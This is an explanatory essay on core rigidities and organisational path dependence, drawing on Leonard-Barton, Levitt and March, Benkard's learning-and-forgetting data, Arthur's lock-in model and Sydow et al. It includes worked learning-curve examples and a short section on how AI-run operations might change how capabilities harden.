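# Core Rigidities: How Accumulated Operational Choices Close Off a Firm's Strategic Options, and What Changes When AI Runs the Operations

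## What are core rigidities, and what does path dependence mean?

A core rigidity is a strength that has become an obstacle. Over years of practice, a company or public agency builds up skills, machines, software, pay schemes and shared convictions that together make it better than others at a particular kind of work. Management researchers call this combination a core capability. When customers, technology or the organisation's own aims change, the same combination can keep the organisation doing the old kind of work, and the capability is then a core rigidity. Path dependence is the broader process in which early choices, reinforced by feedback, progressively narrow later ones.

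Dorothy Leonard-Barton, of Harvard's business school, introduced the term "core rigidities" in a 1992 paper on product development. The paper was reprinted as a book chapter under her later name, Leonard (2011), *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, it was cited nearly 3,000 times in its first 18 years.

IBM is a standard example of core rigidities. It had grown strong by selling mainframes, the large central computers on which businesses kept their records. When the computer market changed in the 1990s, IBM's management failed to respond. The Open University's *Technological innovation* (2016), a free course that relies heavily on Leonard's work, blames insularity, meaning a culture in which nobody challenges what currently succeeds. The course calls this explanation widely accepted but gives little other support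 for it. The explanation calls for some caution because everyone who writes about IBM knows how the decade went, and it is easy to blame a closed culture after any firm does badly. Still, IBM's trouble could start without the company getting worse at anything. The course uses the management writer Danny Miller's phrase "doing the wrong thing well" to describe this kind of failure.

### Twenty projects in five firms

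Leonard's evidence consists of 20 case studies of development projects in five firms: Ford, the steelmaker Chaparral, Hewlett-Packard and two companies she left anonymous. Some projects aimed at a new product and others at a new production process. Development projects are a sensible place to look for the effect because the people on them have to use what the firm already knows to make something it has never made, so they run into the limits of that knowledge early.

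She examined each part of a capability for ways it helped the projects and ways it made the firm inflexible, and found both. She concluded that project managers face a paradox, since they need the firm's capabilities but those same capabilities get in their way. She also saw projects as part of the remedy, because a project that conflicts with the firm's habits shows the need for change and may lead to that change.

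Chaparral is an example of the good side. In March 1991 the night crew at its mill in Midlothian, Texas, cast the country's first production run of "near net-shape" steel beams, which leave the mould already close to their final form. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Factory as a Learning Laboratory*, this was 27 months after someone sketched the idea on a napkin. In between, the firm designed, modelled, piloted and built the line, with expertise from five companies on three continents. Gordon Forward, the chief executive, said that turning new technology into products quickly was one of the firm's core competencies ("competence" and "capability" are near-synonyms in this literature).

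Research on some of the same firms also produced a more favorable account. *Regaining the Lead in Manufacturing* (Bowen, 1994) presented the findings of 27 academics and executives who had formed a group in 1988 and studied development projects at Chaparral, Ford, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and Eastman Kodak. They listed seven elements of the most successful projects, with core capabilities first, and praised good projects for generating new capabilities. For example, Digital's work on high-density disk drives in the 1980s gave the company both a product and lasting expertise. Leonard belonged to the group and co-wrote one of its three articles, but her 1992 paper had already described how this kind of expertise causes problems later.

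Leonard calls her 20 cases "illustrative data", which is fair. They show that capabilities can obstruct development projects and which parts of the organisation are involved. They cannot show how often this happens, or how long a capability usually helps a firm before it starts to hinder it. The five firms are also not a random sample, because all of them let researchers into their development work.

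According to AcaWiki, most writers who cite Leonard's paper use it as a disclaimer, briefly acknowledging that capabilities can also do harm, and few have followed up on that harm. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, similarly complain that later studies treat core rigidities as simply the negative side of capabilities and pay little attention to the four-part framework Leonard built for analysing them. This is a pity, because the framework is the most useful part of Leonard's paper.

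### The four dimensions of a capability

Leonard divides a core capability into skills and knowledge, technical systems, management systems, and values. Earlier researchers mostly considered only the first three.

Skills and knowledge are what employees know and can do. Leonard distinguishes general scientific knowledge, knowledge shared across an industry, and knowledge specific to one firm, which is the hardest to write down or transfer. The Open University's example of firm-specific knowledge is the supermarket chain Tesco, which learned to manage very large bodies of customer data through years of running a loyalty card and an online shop. A rival could buy the same computers and hire good programmers but would still lack that experience. Slow learning also makes it harder for the firm itself to change. If a skill takes a decade to develop, its replacement may take about as long, and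 in the meantime the firm has learned one kind of thing at the expense of others. Leonard-Barton (1995), in *Wellsprings of Knowledge*, the book that followed the paper, lists the symptoms, including limited problem solving, limited experimentation and the screening out of new knowledge.

Technical systems are the machines, databases and software. They are the most tangible part, and probably the only one that remains when the staff go home. Firms modify their equipment as they learn, and each modification stores knowledge that remains usable after the person who had the idea has left. This is very useful as long as the work stays the same. Once the work changes, the firm has equipment designed for old problems, and perhaps nobody who remembers what those problems were. The course uses the mainframe as its example of a technology that eventually became a rigidity in many organisations.

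Management systems cover recruitment, training, incentives and the rules managers use to direct people's effort. They steer learning, since employees learn what the firm hires, trains and pays them to learn. Managers who avoid every risk, or who rely on blame and punishment, can prevent a capability from forming. Even well-meant systems are hard to adapt. In *Organizational rigidity, incentives and technological change*, Kaplan and Henderson ask why established firms find it so difficult to design suitable incentives for the people they put in charge of new ventures.

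Values are convictions about what kind of work is worth doing and whose knowledge counts. Leonard holds that the other three dimensions are rooted in them, and they are probably the hardest to change. They are often as old as the firm and go back to its founders. People who share them apply for jobs there, while others stay away or leave, so the workforce renews the values without anyone trying. Values also determine which proposals for new products look legitimate, and a proposal that offends them may be dropped before anyone compares its costs and returns. *Shifting Cultural Gears in Technology-Driven Industries*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, observes that many senior managers avoid the subject of culture because it is invisible and difficult to measure. It concludes that firms that alter strategy, structure, processes or rewards but leave cultural assumptions alone almost always fail.

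"Almost always" is a strong phrase, and nobody has ranked the four dimensions by measurement. The ranking rests on the argument that if values support everything else, a change that leaves them alone will tend to wear off. But the dimensions also depend on each other in other ways. The Open University's writers insist that a capability is a property of the whole combination, so a machine without people who can use it, or skilled people without any control over what they do, amounts to no capability. On that view, replacing any single part is likely to disappoint.

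In her 1995 book, Leonard wrote that "a firm's strengths are also – simultaneously – its weaknesses". Taken literally, this makes every core capability a core rigidity from its first day, which makes the second term redundant. Elsewhere in the book she says more specifically that capabilities turn into rigidities when a firm carries them to an extreme or when the competitive environment changes. It seems best to keep these two conditions separate from the literal claim. Learning any capability leaves an organisation with other things it did not learn, and the capability becomes a rigidity when the organisation needs one of them. A hospital that performs robotic surgery before its rivals do has an advantage, which it loses once every hospital has the robots. The capability has not become a rigidity at that point, because the robots still do what the hospital wants. It would become one if the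 best treatment stopped being surgery and the hospital kept steering patients to the operating theatre.

### From daily work to strategy

Capabilities are made up of smaller parts, including routines. A routine is a recognisable pattern of action that several people or machines repeat together, such as the way a ward hands over its patients at the end of a shift. Routines usually have an official description and usually depart from it. Staff meet a constraint that the manual's author did not foresee, somebody finds a way round it, and the workaround becomes normal practice. Such a workaround is a typical operational choice, a day-to-day decision about how work is done, made without intending to set strategy. It may suit the group that invented it but suit the rest of the organisation badly. Repetition then improves the familiar method through learning, while the untried one does not improve.

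Schreyoegg and Kliesch (2007) stress that capabilities grow this way inside a social setting peculiar to each organisation, which is one reason rivals find them hard to copy. In a paper that shaped much of the later work on strategy, Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) argue that a firm's competitive advantage depends partly on the path it has adopted or inherited. Most of the people who work within a firm's capabilities inherited them and had no part in the choices that produced them.

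When enough small choices point the same way, an organisation has a strategy that nobody planned. Henry Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. A deliberate strategy is a pattern that people intended before they carried it out, and an emergent strategy is one that formed despite their intentions or without any. Mintzberg and Waters (1985) placed eight types of strategy on a continuum between the two. The planned strategy, in which leaders spell out their intentions and control the execution, is near the deliberate end. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set broad limits and let others act within them. The consensus strategy, in which people converge on a pattern without central direction, is towards the emergent end. Mintzberg thought that almost all strategies were at least partly emergent, and ordinary corporate practice is consistent with this. Oregon State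 University's *Intended and Realized Strategies* describes headquarters issuing targets and budgets while division managers have considerable freedom to adjust and experiment.

In an invented example, a city's permit office handles two kinds of application, house extensions and large industrial sites. The extensions are quick, so clerks take them first, and the office buys software suited to extensions. When engineers retire, the manager hires people who know the software. After eight years the office approves an extension in two days but has nobody who can assess a chemical plant. Nobody proposed giving up on industrial sites at any meeting, but the office's actions over those years form a pattern of doing so.

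### Options that are gone and options out of reach

Now suppose the city council decides that it wants factories after all. Whether it can have them depends on its remaining strategic options, which are the courses an organisation could still take within the time and money it has. The limits on time and money matter most in this definition, but planners tend to leave them out.

An option is gone when no effort would bring it back. For example, the city may have sold its only industrial land for housing, or a national law may have moved permits for chemical plants to another authority. People generally notice these losses because a dated contract or statute records them. A foreclosed option still exists on paper but can no longer be reached in time or at a bearable cost. The permit office may be legally entitled to assess a chemical plant, and may even list the service, but assessing one properly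 would mean hiring engineers, rebuilding the software and training everyone. If that takes three years and the investor will wait only one, the option is foreclosed.

An option is open only if the organisation can reach it in the time available and can bear the switching cost. Switching cost here means everything lost or spent in moving from one way of working to another, including the period of poorer performance. While the permit office retrains, for example, permits for house extensions will take longer than two days, and householders will complain.

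An option can therefore close without anybody in the organisation doing anything. If the investor's deadline falls from four years to one, the office loses an option even though its staff haven't changed. The option can reopen if the council finds more money or the investor becomes more patient. Two offices with identical habits can also have different options because one is backed by a richer city. This makes foreclosure harder to detect than outright loss, because somebody has to estimate how long a change would take, and the people best placed to do so are usually busy with existing work. Lock-in is a stronger condition, with its own formal theory, in which an organisation keeps repeating one pattern even when better ones are available.

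### When AI systems make the routine choices

In all of this, people make the small choices. Clerks decide which file to open first, mill crews adjust the mould, and people develop skill through repetition. In an AI-run operation, AI systems make most of the routine decisions, and people supervise or handle exceptions. This may change how capabilities build up and whether they harden. AI systems make far more decisions in a day than a team of clerks, so commitments might pile up faster. Fewer people would watch them form, and after some years fewer might know how to do the work any other way. But a firm can replace software without waiting for a generation of employees to retire, and a machine that can take on a new task in an afternoon would remove much of the delay that puts options out of reach. Leonard's four dimensions help to sort these possibilities. An AI system is a technical system,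 but it also takes over part of the skills, and whoever sets its objectives has written down, perhaps unintentionally, some of the organisation's values.

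## How does repeating one choice make the others more expensive?

In the invented permit office, house extensions became quicker with practice. Industrial applications took no more work than before until the engineers retired, but each year they compared worse with an extension that took two days. Practice reduces the work the chosen method takes, and that alone makes every alternative more demanding by comparison. The alternatives can then also take more work than they used to, because organisations can lose skills they do not use.

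### The competency trap

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, explained how practice can keep an organisation using a worse method, which they called a competency trap. They point out that organisations get better at the methods they use, which simple theories of learning leave out when they describe an organisation trying several methods and keeping whatever works. For example, an office that is finding out which software suits it is also getting better at whichever program it uses most. Its results with each program therefore depend partly on how good the program could be and partly on how much practice the staff have had.

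Staff then use the familiar method more, get better results with practice, and so have a reason to use it again. If that method also has the highest potential, this is ordinary, useful specialisation. The organisation becomes trapped when an inferior method gives good results early on, so it keeps practising that method and never gets enough experience with the superior one to do well with it.

This can happen even when managers are careful, because at each decision the familiar method does perform better, and a manager who compares it honestly with the alternative will choose it. Levitt and March add that the first choice may have rested on a small difference or near accident that repetition turned into a settled arrangement. They extend the point to whole industries, where the economist Brian Arthur has modelled how technologies gain adopters.

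### A worked example

The arithmetic of learning by doing comes from aircraft factories. In the 1930s, and again with data from the Second World War, researchers found that the labour needed for each airframe fell steadily as the number already built went up. The rule is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and a is a constant that measures how fast costs fall. Levitt and March report that it fits production costs reasonably well for many products, firms and countries, though the rate of learning varies a great deal. On an 80% curve, each doubling of cumulative use cuts the unit cost to 80% of what it was. So 2^(−a) = 0.8, which gives a = 0.322. On a 70% curve, a = 0.515. Both rates occur in real factories. The 80% curve is the classic one for airframes, and the economist Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found a 70% curve for the first 112 planes of one Lockheed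 airliner.

Suppose method A costs 10 (in hours or pounds) the first time and follows an 80% learning curve, while method B costs 12 and follows a 70% curve. If an organisation used B from the start, the second use would cost 8.40 against 8.00 for A, but the third would cost 6.82 against 7.02. By the seventh use, B would have cost less in total.

An organisation that always picks whichever method is cheaper today never finds out what the other would cost after repeated use. If A costs 10 and B costs 12 on the first day, it picks A. On the second day A costs 8 and B, still untried, costs 12. The gap has grown from 2 to 4, and it widens each time the organisation uses A again.

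Now suppose somebody insists on switching to B after ten uses of A:

1. A's cost at its tenth use is 10 × 10^(−0.322) = 4.77.
2. B costs the same when 12 × n^(−0.515) = 4.77, so n = (12 ÷ 4.77)^(1 ÷ 0.515), or about 6 uses.
3. B's first six uses cost 12, 8.40, 6.82, 5.88, 5.24 and 4.77, which adds up to 43.1. Six more uses of A at 4.77 would have cost 28.6. The extra cost is 14.5.

The other rows below come from the same steps after 100 and 1,000 uses of A. The last column continues the sum until B's later savings offset the early losses.

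| Uses of A so far | Cost of A now | Uses before B matches it | Extra cost up to then | Uses before the switch pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.77 | 6 | 14.5 | 17 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 25 | 44 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 107 | 105 | about 405 |

These figures are based on A's cost staying fixed at its level at the switch, which favours B. Compared with an A that kept improving, B needs about 9, 30 and 115 uses to catch up.

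In this example, B's first use costs 12 both on the first day and after a thousand uses of A. Switching still becomes more expensive because the organisation gives up more by not using A. After ten uses of A, the extra cost of learning B equals the cost of about three further uses of A, and after a thousand it equals the cost of about 97.

Whether 107 uses is a lot depends on how often the work comes up. A warehouse that packs 200 parcels a day reaches 107 in just over half a day. A permit office that handles ten industrial applications a year needs nearly eleven years, and by then an investor would have built the factory somewhere else. On the definitions used here, the option is still open to the warehouse but foreclosed for the permit office, although both face the same curves.

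Staying with A can also be the right decision. After a thousand uses of A, an organisation that expects to do the work only 300 more times would lose money by switching. One that expects another thousand uses would spend about 690 if it switched to B and about 960 if it stayed with A, even though A would keep improving. It is therefore fair to call A a trap only when enough work lies ahead to repay the cost of learning B, and the amount of work needed grows with each use of A.

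Levitt and March argue that the trap is a particular danger where newer methods are better than older ones, because the organisation has already put its practice into the old ones. It is less likely to last when the new method is much better. If B followed a 60% curve, for example, it would match A's thousandth use after 26 uses instead of 107. They add that learning quickly within a new method also lowers the risk, but learning quickly which method to prefer raises it, because the organisation decides on little evidence. A does better after one trial of each, but after three trials of each, B's latest result is better.

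Falling costs may not come from practice alone. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. Output per worker had risen sharply, and economists had treated such gains as a textbook case of learning by doing. Thompson found that the gains came with more capital per worker and lower quality, measured by a ship's chance of developing fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. If equipment and lower quality explain part of a fall in cost, practice explains less of it, and an organisation could close part of the cost gap for a new method by equipping it equally well.

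### Why learning favours the near and the successful

Managers can't look up the answer in the table, because nobody has used B and so they don't know its curve. The ordinary feedback they get also pushes them towards A. Levinthal and March (1993) explain why in *The Myopia of Learning*. They distinguish exploitation, which is using and refining what the organisation already knows, from exploration, which is the search for new knowledge. Exploitation brings more certain returns, sooner and closer to where people are working. The first trials of something new usually go worse than the old way. Managers who often change jobs have even less reason to wait for the benefits of exploration.

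They describe three kinds of short-sightedness that follow. First, learners neglect the long run. Ford kept driving down the cost of its Model T, and then found switching to the Model A so difficult that it had to shut its factory for a considerable time. Second, learners neglect the larger system they belong to. A firm that explores bears the cost, while its discoveries spread to others, so each firm does best by copying, and if they all copy, none of them discovers anything new. Third, learners neglect failure. People settle into work they are good at, fail less often, and come to overrate their chances in work they have never done. Promotion makes this worse, because organisations promote people who have succeeded, some of them through luck.

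Each gain in competence also raises the opportunity cost of trying anything else, as the last row of the table shows. Conversely, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* notes that time spent on new alternatives slows the improvement of existing skills.

Learning in one part of an organisation can also replace learning in another. Levinthal and March give the example of an arms manufacturer facing a shrinking American military budget. Its operating managers sensibly find military customers abroad. Sales hold up, so senior managers feel less pressure to ask whether the firm should be making something else. A firm whose lower levels adjust well can therefore go longer without reviewing its strategy.

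Simply experimenting more can lead to what Levinthal and March call a failure trap. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. If an organisation does not lower its targets to allow for this, it abandons one new method after another too early. In the worked example, an organisation that switched to B after ten uses of A and gave up after five tries would have incurred nearly all of the 14.5 loss and gained nothing. Levinthal and March think too little exploration is the more common problem. Their argument is theoretical, supported by scattered cases and a simple model, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it decides a firm's fate.

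### What happens to methods nobody uses

So far B's price has stayed at 12 no matter how long the organisation ignores it. That may be right for a method nobody has ever tried, but it understates the price of one the organisation used to know and has stopped using.

Benkard's evidence on this comes from the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and gave him the direct labour hours for each plane. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. The hours at first fell along a normal learning curve, reaching 226,000 for plane 112, about one-sixth of the first plane's hours. They then rose again, which a standard learning curve cannot explain.

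Benkard checked whether a strike or idle workers could explain the peaks in labour hours per plane. Lockheed's machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but hours reached a later peak at plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. If the firm had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high.

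He then treated experience as a stock that shrinks every month:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E is the stock of experience, q is the number of planes built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The standard learning curve assumes that δ is 1, but Benkard estimated it at 0.96. At that rate, a firm that built nothing would have 0.96^12, or 61%, of its experience left after 12 months and half after about 17. Including δ removed more than three-quarters of the variation that the standard curve had left unexplained. With δ at 0.96 and a steady rate of production, the stock can never exceed 25 months' output, so in this model a factory's skill depends mostly on what it has done in the last few years.

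An organisation that had used method B a hundred times could do it for about 1.12. If it then stopped, the next use at Lockheed's rate would cost about 1.44 after one year, 2.39 after three years and 3.96 after five.

Experience also carried over only partly to related work. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version, the L-1011-500, in the same plants. Benkard estimated that about 70% of what workers had learned on one version applied to the other. The first shortened plane therefore needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the old type would have. Building both versions in equal numbers would have kept labour per plane about 11% higher than building only one, which is a rough measure of the extra labour needed to maintain two skills, even very similar ones.

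Aircraft executives told Benkard that disrupting production, even to improve efficiency, could set back productivity by upsetting workers' routines. He reports that firms therefore keep their existing processes as long as possible. This is a sensible way to protect experience, but it can also keep firms in a competency trap.

The 61% figure probably does not apply to most organisations. Benkard notes that Lockheed could have lost experience because people left or changed jobs, even if no individual forgot anything. Under its union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs that fell vacant, and during layoffs they could displace junior colleagues. One opening could move as many as ten people, all of whom then needed training. An office with stable staff would presumably lose experience more slowly. Benkard doubted that this loss matters in every industry. By his count, researchers had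 documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which are all labour-intensive and have high turnover.

Even the evidence from ships is disputed. Earlier researchers had found rapid forgetting in American wartime shipyards. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found much lower rates that "may well be zero". The evidence from aircraft is also in doubt. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how Nickelsburg and Pilarski analysed the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner in the 1980s, asking whether workers forget when production slows or whether other disruptions raise costs. Restarting an old method costs an organisation more either way, but the remedy differs, because refresher training helps with forgetting and does little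 about a disorganised assembly line.

People forget how to do some kinds of work. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports an experiment in which subjects spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. Forgetting could be considerable for procedural tasks, which require remembering a sequence of steps, and negligible for tasks of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. It depended on how much people had learned and how much time had passed, but not on how fast they had learned. Much office work is procedural, so people who keep their jobs but stop doing the work themselves, for instance because AI systems have taken it over, may forget how to do it. But the experiment had 31 usable subjects and an unfamiliar device, so its results may not apply to a skill that someone has practised for ten years.

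### Why money does not always buy back the time

Even an organisation with plenty of money often cannot buy back what it has lost. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, explain that some assets have no market. A firm has to build its dealers' loyalty, its customers' trust and its own special skills over years of consistent behaviour. Dierickx and Cool compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. Spending on research is the water from the tap, know-how is the level in the tub, and obsolescence is a leak. A manager can raise research spending at once, but know-how still takes time to build up.

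A firm that spends more to build know-how faster gains less than one would expect. Dierickx and Cool call this time compression diseconomies. A student who does a one-year MBA with twice the teaching and effort may still learn less than one who takes two years. Likewise, a firm that doubles its research budget for half the time usually ends up with less know-how than one that spends at the normal rate throughout.

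Catching up is harder still for an organisation that starts from very little, because a firm that already knows a lot about a field finds it easier to learn more. One asset may also depend on another. For example, a manufacturer that gets its ideas for new products from customers' requests needs a service network to hear them. The permit office could hire three chemical engineers in a month, but they would still have to learn how the city's own procedures work on real applications, which can't be rushed.

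Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, trace the problem to the productivity of the process, the length of its cycles and limits on how much an organisation can absorb. Cycle length might matter in fertility clinics, for example, because they wait weeks to learn whether a treatment has worked. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, studied fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. Those that built up experience faster had lower success rates, so they learned less from each case. The effect was stronger in clinics that mainly treated complex cases.

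Other evidence points the opposite way. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that only 12% would have cost more if the firm had gone faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Most of these firms were working more slowly than the cheapest pace, though going faster would presumably have raised costs for any of them at some point. The two studies also measure different things, construction costs and medical skill, and it seems reasonable to expect that money speeds up construction more readily than the development of a doctor's judgement. Dierickx and Cool themselves wrote that many assets do not show these properties.

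Going too slowly is also a problem where experience fades. In Benkard's simulations, building a single model at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have cut the average labour per plane by about 13%, because workers would have had less time to forget what they had learned. An organisation that wants to regain an old skill may therefore have to practise it often enough to outpace forgetting, yet slowly enough to learn from each attempt. The permit office, with its ten industrial applications a year, has little control over the pace.

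Sometimes an organisation can do without the old skill. Xerox repaired its copiers through an extensive service network that a rival would have needed years to match. According to Dierickx and Cool, Canon used its research strength to design copiers that needed much less service. Canon never had to build such a network, and part of Xerox's became obsolete.

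## When is a firm locked in, and not merely set in its ways?

In the worked example, switching from method A to method B cost more the longer an organisation had used A. An organisation may also keep an old method because staff dislike change, a manager is defending a past decision, or the method is still the best one. Lock-in, the last stage of path dependence, is narrower than simply keeping an old method. It results from a self-reinforcing mechanism, a process in which each use of a method raises the benefit of using it again. Economists first explained how whole markets become locked in, and management researchers later adapted the explanation to single organisations.

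### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the explanation in 1983 at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. According to IIASA, his paper on it took six years and 14 rewrites to appear in *The Economic Journal*.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where people start driving cars at about the same time, with no rule about which side of the road to use. Each driver is better off on the side that most others use, so eventually everyone drives on the same side. But nobody can predict which side, even with full knowledge of the drivers' preferences, because the outcome may depend on a dog running into the road.

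His main model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of user in equal numbers. Users arrive in random order, and each chooses once and keeps the choice. Suppose that half of them value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value, for example because experience has led to improvements. A user who prefers A would then choose as follows:

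| Earlier users of A | Earlier users of B | Value of A to this user | Value of B to this user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 27 | B |

This user prefers A by 3, so a lead of more than 3 for B outweighs the preference. Until one technology is that far ahead, users follow their own tastes, and the lead moves up or down by 1 at random. Once B leads by 4, users who prefer A choose B as well. Each of them adds 1 to B's lead, so everyone chooses B from then on. With these numbers, one technology, equally likely to be A or B, gets 4 ahead after 16 users on average. In one case out of eight, the first four users all have the same taste, and everyone after them chooses the same technology.

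A subsidy can undo this only if it comes early or is large. With 2 earlier users of A and 6 of B, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the user in the table to choose A instead. With 2 users of A and 20 of B, the subsidy would have to exceed 15. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), therefore concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change the outcome.

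The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose all users have the same preferences, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 7 plus 2 for each. The first user compares 10 with 7 and picks A, the second compares 11 with 7 and does the same, and nobody tries B. Yet if eight users all chose B, they would get 112 in total, compared with 108 if they all chose A. This is the competency trap again, with a series of separate users instead of one organisation.

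Arthur's lock-in result depends on benefits that grow with use. If they shrink instead, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out, users move to the less-used technology and both survive. Arthur adds that both can also survive if the benefits eventually stop growing, and learning curves do flatten. His basic model assumes the benefits grow forever, which makes lock-in more certain than it would be in many real markets.

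### From markets to organisations

Management researchers have used the term "path dependence" loosely. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, found more than eighty articles that referred to it in three leading journals between 1995 and 2008, and thought most authors used it as a metaphor for the influence of the past. Every organisation has a past, so in that sense all are path dependent. Their own theory applies to fewer cases and has three phases.

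In the preformation phase, an organisation has many options, although its customs and rules already favour some. It makes a choice whose consequences nobody can foresee. If that choice sets off a self-reinforcing mechanism, the organisation has passed a critical juncture, and the formation phase begins. One pattern of work now brings growing benefits, and reversing the first choice becomes harder, though still possible. In the lock-in phase, the pattern is fixed. New employees adopt it too, and the organisation continues with it even when a better alternative appears.

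In the invented permit office, the critical juncture might be the purchase of software suited to house extensions. Before that, the manager could have changed the order of work with a memo. Afterwards, the software and each new clerk who knew it made each other more useful to the office.

Separating the phases removes a confusion in the older theory, in which Arthur listed unpredictability, inflexibility and possible inefficiency as properties of the whole process. Sydow and colleagues point out that the outcome is unpredictable only at the start and inflexible only at the end. The first choice may also have been efficient when the organisation made it.

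Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch define organisational path dependence as a "rigidified, potentially inefficient action pattern" that results from positive feedback and the unintended consequences of earlier decisions. They say "potentially" because a locked-in organisation may do well for years and suffer only when circumstances change. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020) uses the term "rationality shift" for the change from doing well to suffering, which is when a core capability becomes a core rigidity.

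In Arthur's market, lock-in is a single outcome, because everyone buys B. Sydow and colleagues compare an organisation's lock-in to a corridor. Employees interpret and apply rules differently, and managers can order people to stop doing something wasteful, so behaviour never becomes completely fixed, but the underlying pattern does. The permit office could redesign its forms, take applications online and change the order in which clerks open files, and still be unable to assess a chemical plant. The corridor is more realistic than a single outcome but harder to test, because somebody has to decide which changes would count as leaving it.

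### Four ways a pattern reinforces itself

Coordination effects arise because a rule saves more effort when more people follow it. If everyone in an office works the same hours, anyone can call a meeting without first asking who will be there. The more colleagues keep standard hours, the more an employee who would rather start at noon gives up by doing so, just as a user who prefers A gives up more by choosing it when B is far ahead.

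Complementarity effects arise when practices work better together than apart, so that doing both costs less than the total cost of doing each separately. Sydow and colleagues give the example of Fordism, which combined mass production, low-skilled workers who were easy to hire and fire, and a strict hierarchy. A factory that hired skilled workers but changed nothing else would have paid higher wages for skills that the assembly line could not use. Each part therefore gave managers a reason to keep the others.

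Learning effects are the cost reductions that come with practice, and they also produce the competency trap. These reductions shrink as practice continues, so learning pushes an organisation along its path less and less strongly. Sydow and colleagues note that gains from coordination and complementarity often add to this push. A successful firm that directs all its learning at its few strengths becomes simpler and narrower as it improves.

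Adaptive expectation effects occur when people prefer what they expect others to prefer. A department may adopt a new "best practice" because it expects other departments to do so and does not want to be the odd one out. Sydow and colleagues also give the example of Theory X, the management writer Douglas McGregor's term for the belief that employees are lazy, avoid responsibility and care only about pay. Managers who believe this impose strict controls, and employees respond by becoming passive. The managers then take the passivity as proof that they were right.

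Theory X differs from the other cases because its feedback strengthens a belief, and nobody in that office gains more from the controls each year. Sydow and colleagues deliberately include this kind of feedback, since they think emotions, biases and office politics can also reinforce a pattern. That is plausible, but it is less precise than Arthur's model, where one can calculate the lead at which users switch.

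### Other reasons for staying put

Suppose a hospital has scheduled its operations on paper cards for thirty years, perhaps because it once spent a lot on the cards and cabinets. That money is a sunk cost, which the hospital cannot recover, so it should not affect whether the hospital keeps using the cards. Sydow and colleagues add that if past spending were enough to create path dependence, every investment would create it.

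Perhaps the cards never worked well, and the manager who chose them keeps spending on them to avoid admitting a mistake. Researchers call this escalating commitment. A path-dependent pattern, by contrast, begins with a period of success.

Or the founders may have used cards because every hospital did then, and nobody has changed it since. This is imprinting, in which founding conditions shape an organisation for decades. Schreyögg and Sydow (2011), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, cite a study of the Paris Opera that traces its later structure to its founding in 1669. They stress that an imprinted pattern is complete from the start, whereas a path takes shape through later events that nobody could have foreseen. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to a reprint of Arthur's article, similarly separates path dependence from sensitivity to initial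 conditions.

The hospital may also keep its cards because patients and regulators expect reliability, which fixed procedures provide. In the theory of structural inertia, all organisations become rigid in this way, particularly as they grow and age. Path dependence affects only some of them.

The hospital is locked in if other people have arranged their work around the cards, as when surgeons plan their weeks by them and wards order supplies from them. Each arrangement makes the cards more useful to everyone else, so replacing them gets harder every year, even if nobody spends more money on them or has any pride at stake.

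An observer who arrives in the thirtieth year may not see this happening. In their 2020 article, Sydow and colleagues say that the self-reinforcing growth stops once lock-in sets in, and that other practices then hold the pattern in place. They describe a case study of an organisation with extremely long working hours, where recruitment, project prices, internal meetings and even calculation tables had all come to be based on those hours. But they also think that self-reinforcing mechanisms drive this spread to other practices, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such mechanisms have stopped. Whether or not the growth has stopped, a researcher has to look for it in the organisation's past.

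### How common is harmful lock-in?

Two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad choice that people could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that they think other writers confuse:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing.
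- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- Third-degree path dependence means that a better course was feasible, people had the information to recognise it, and they still did not take it.

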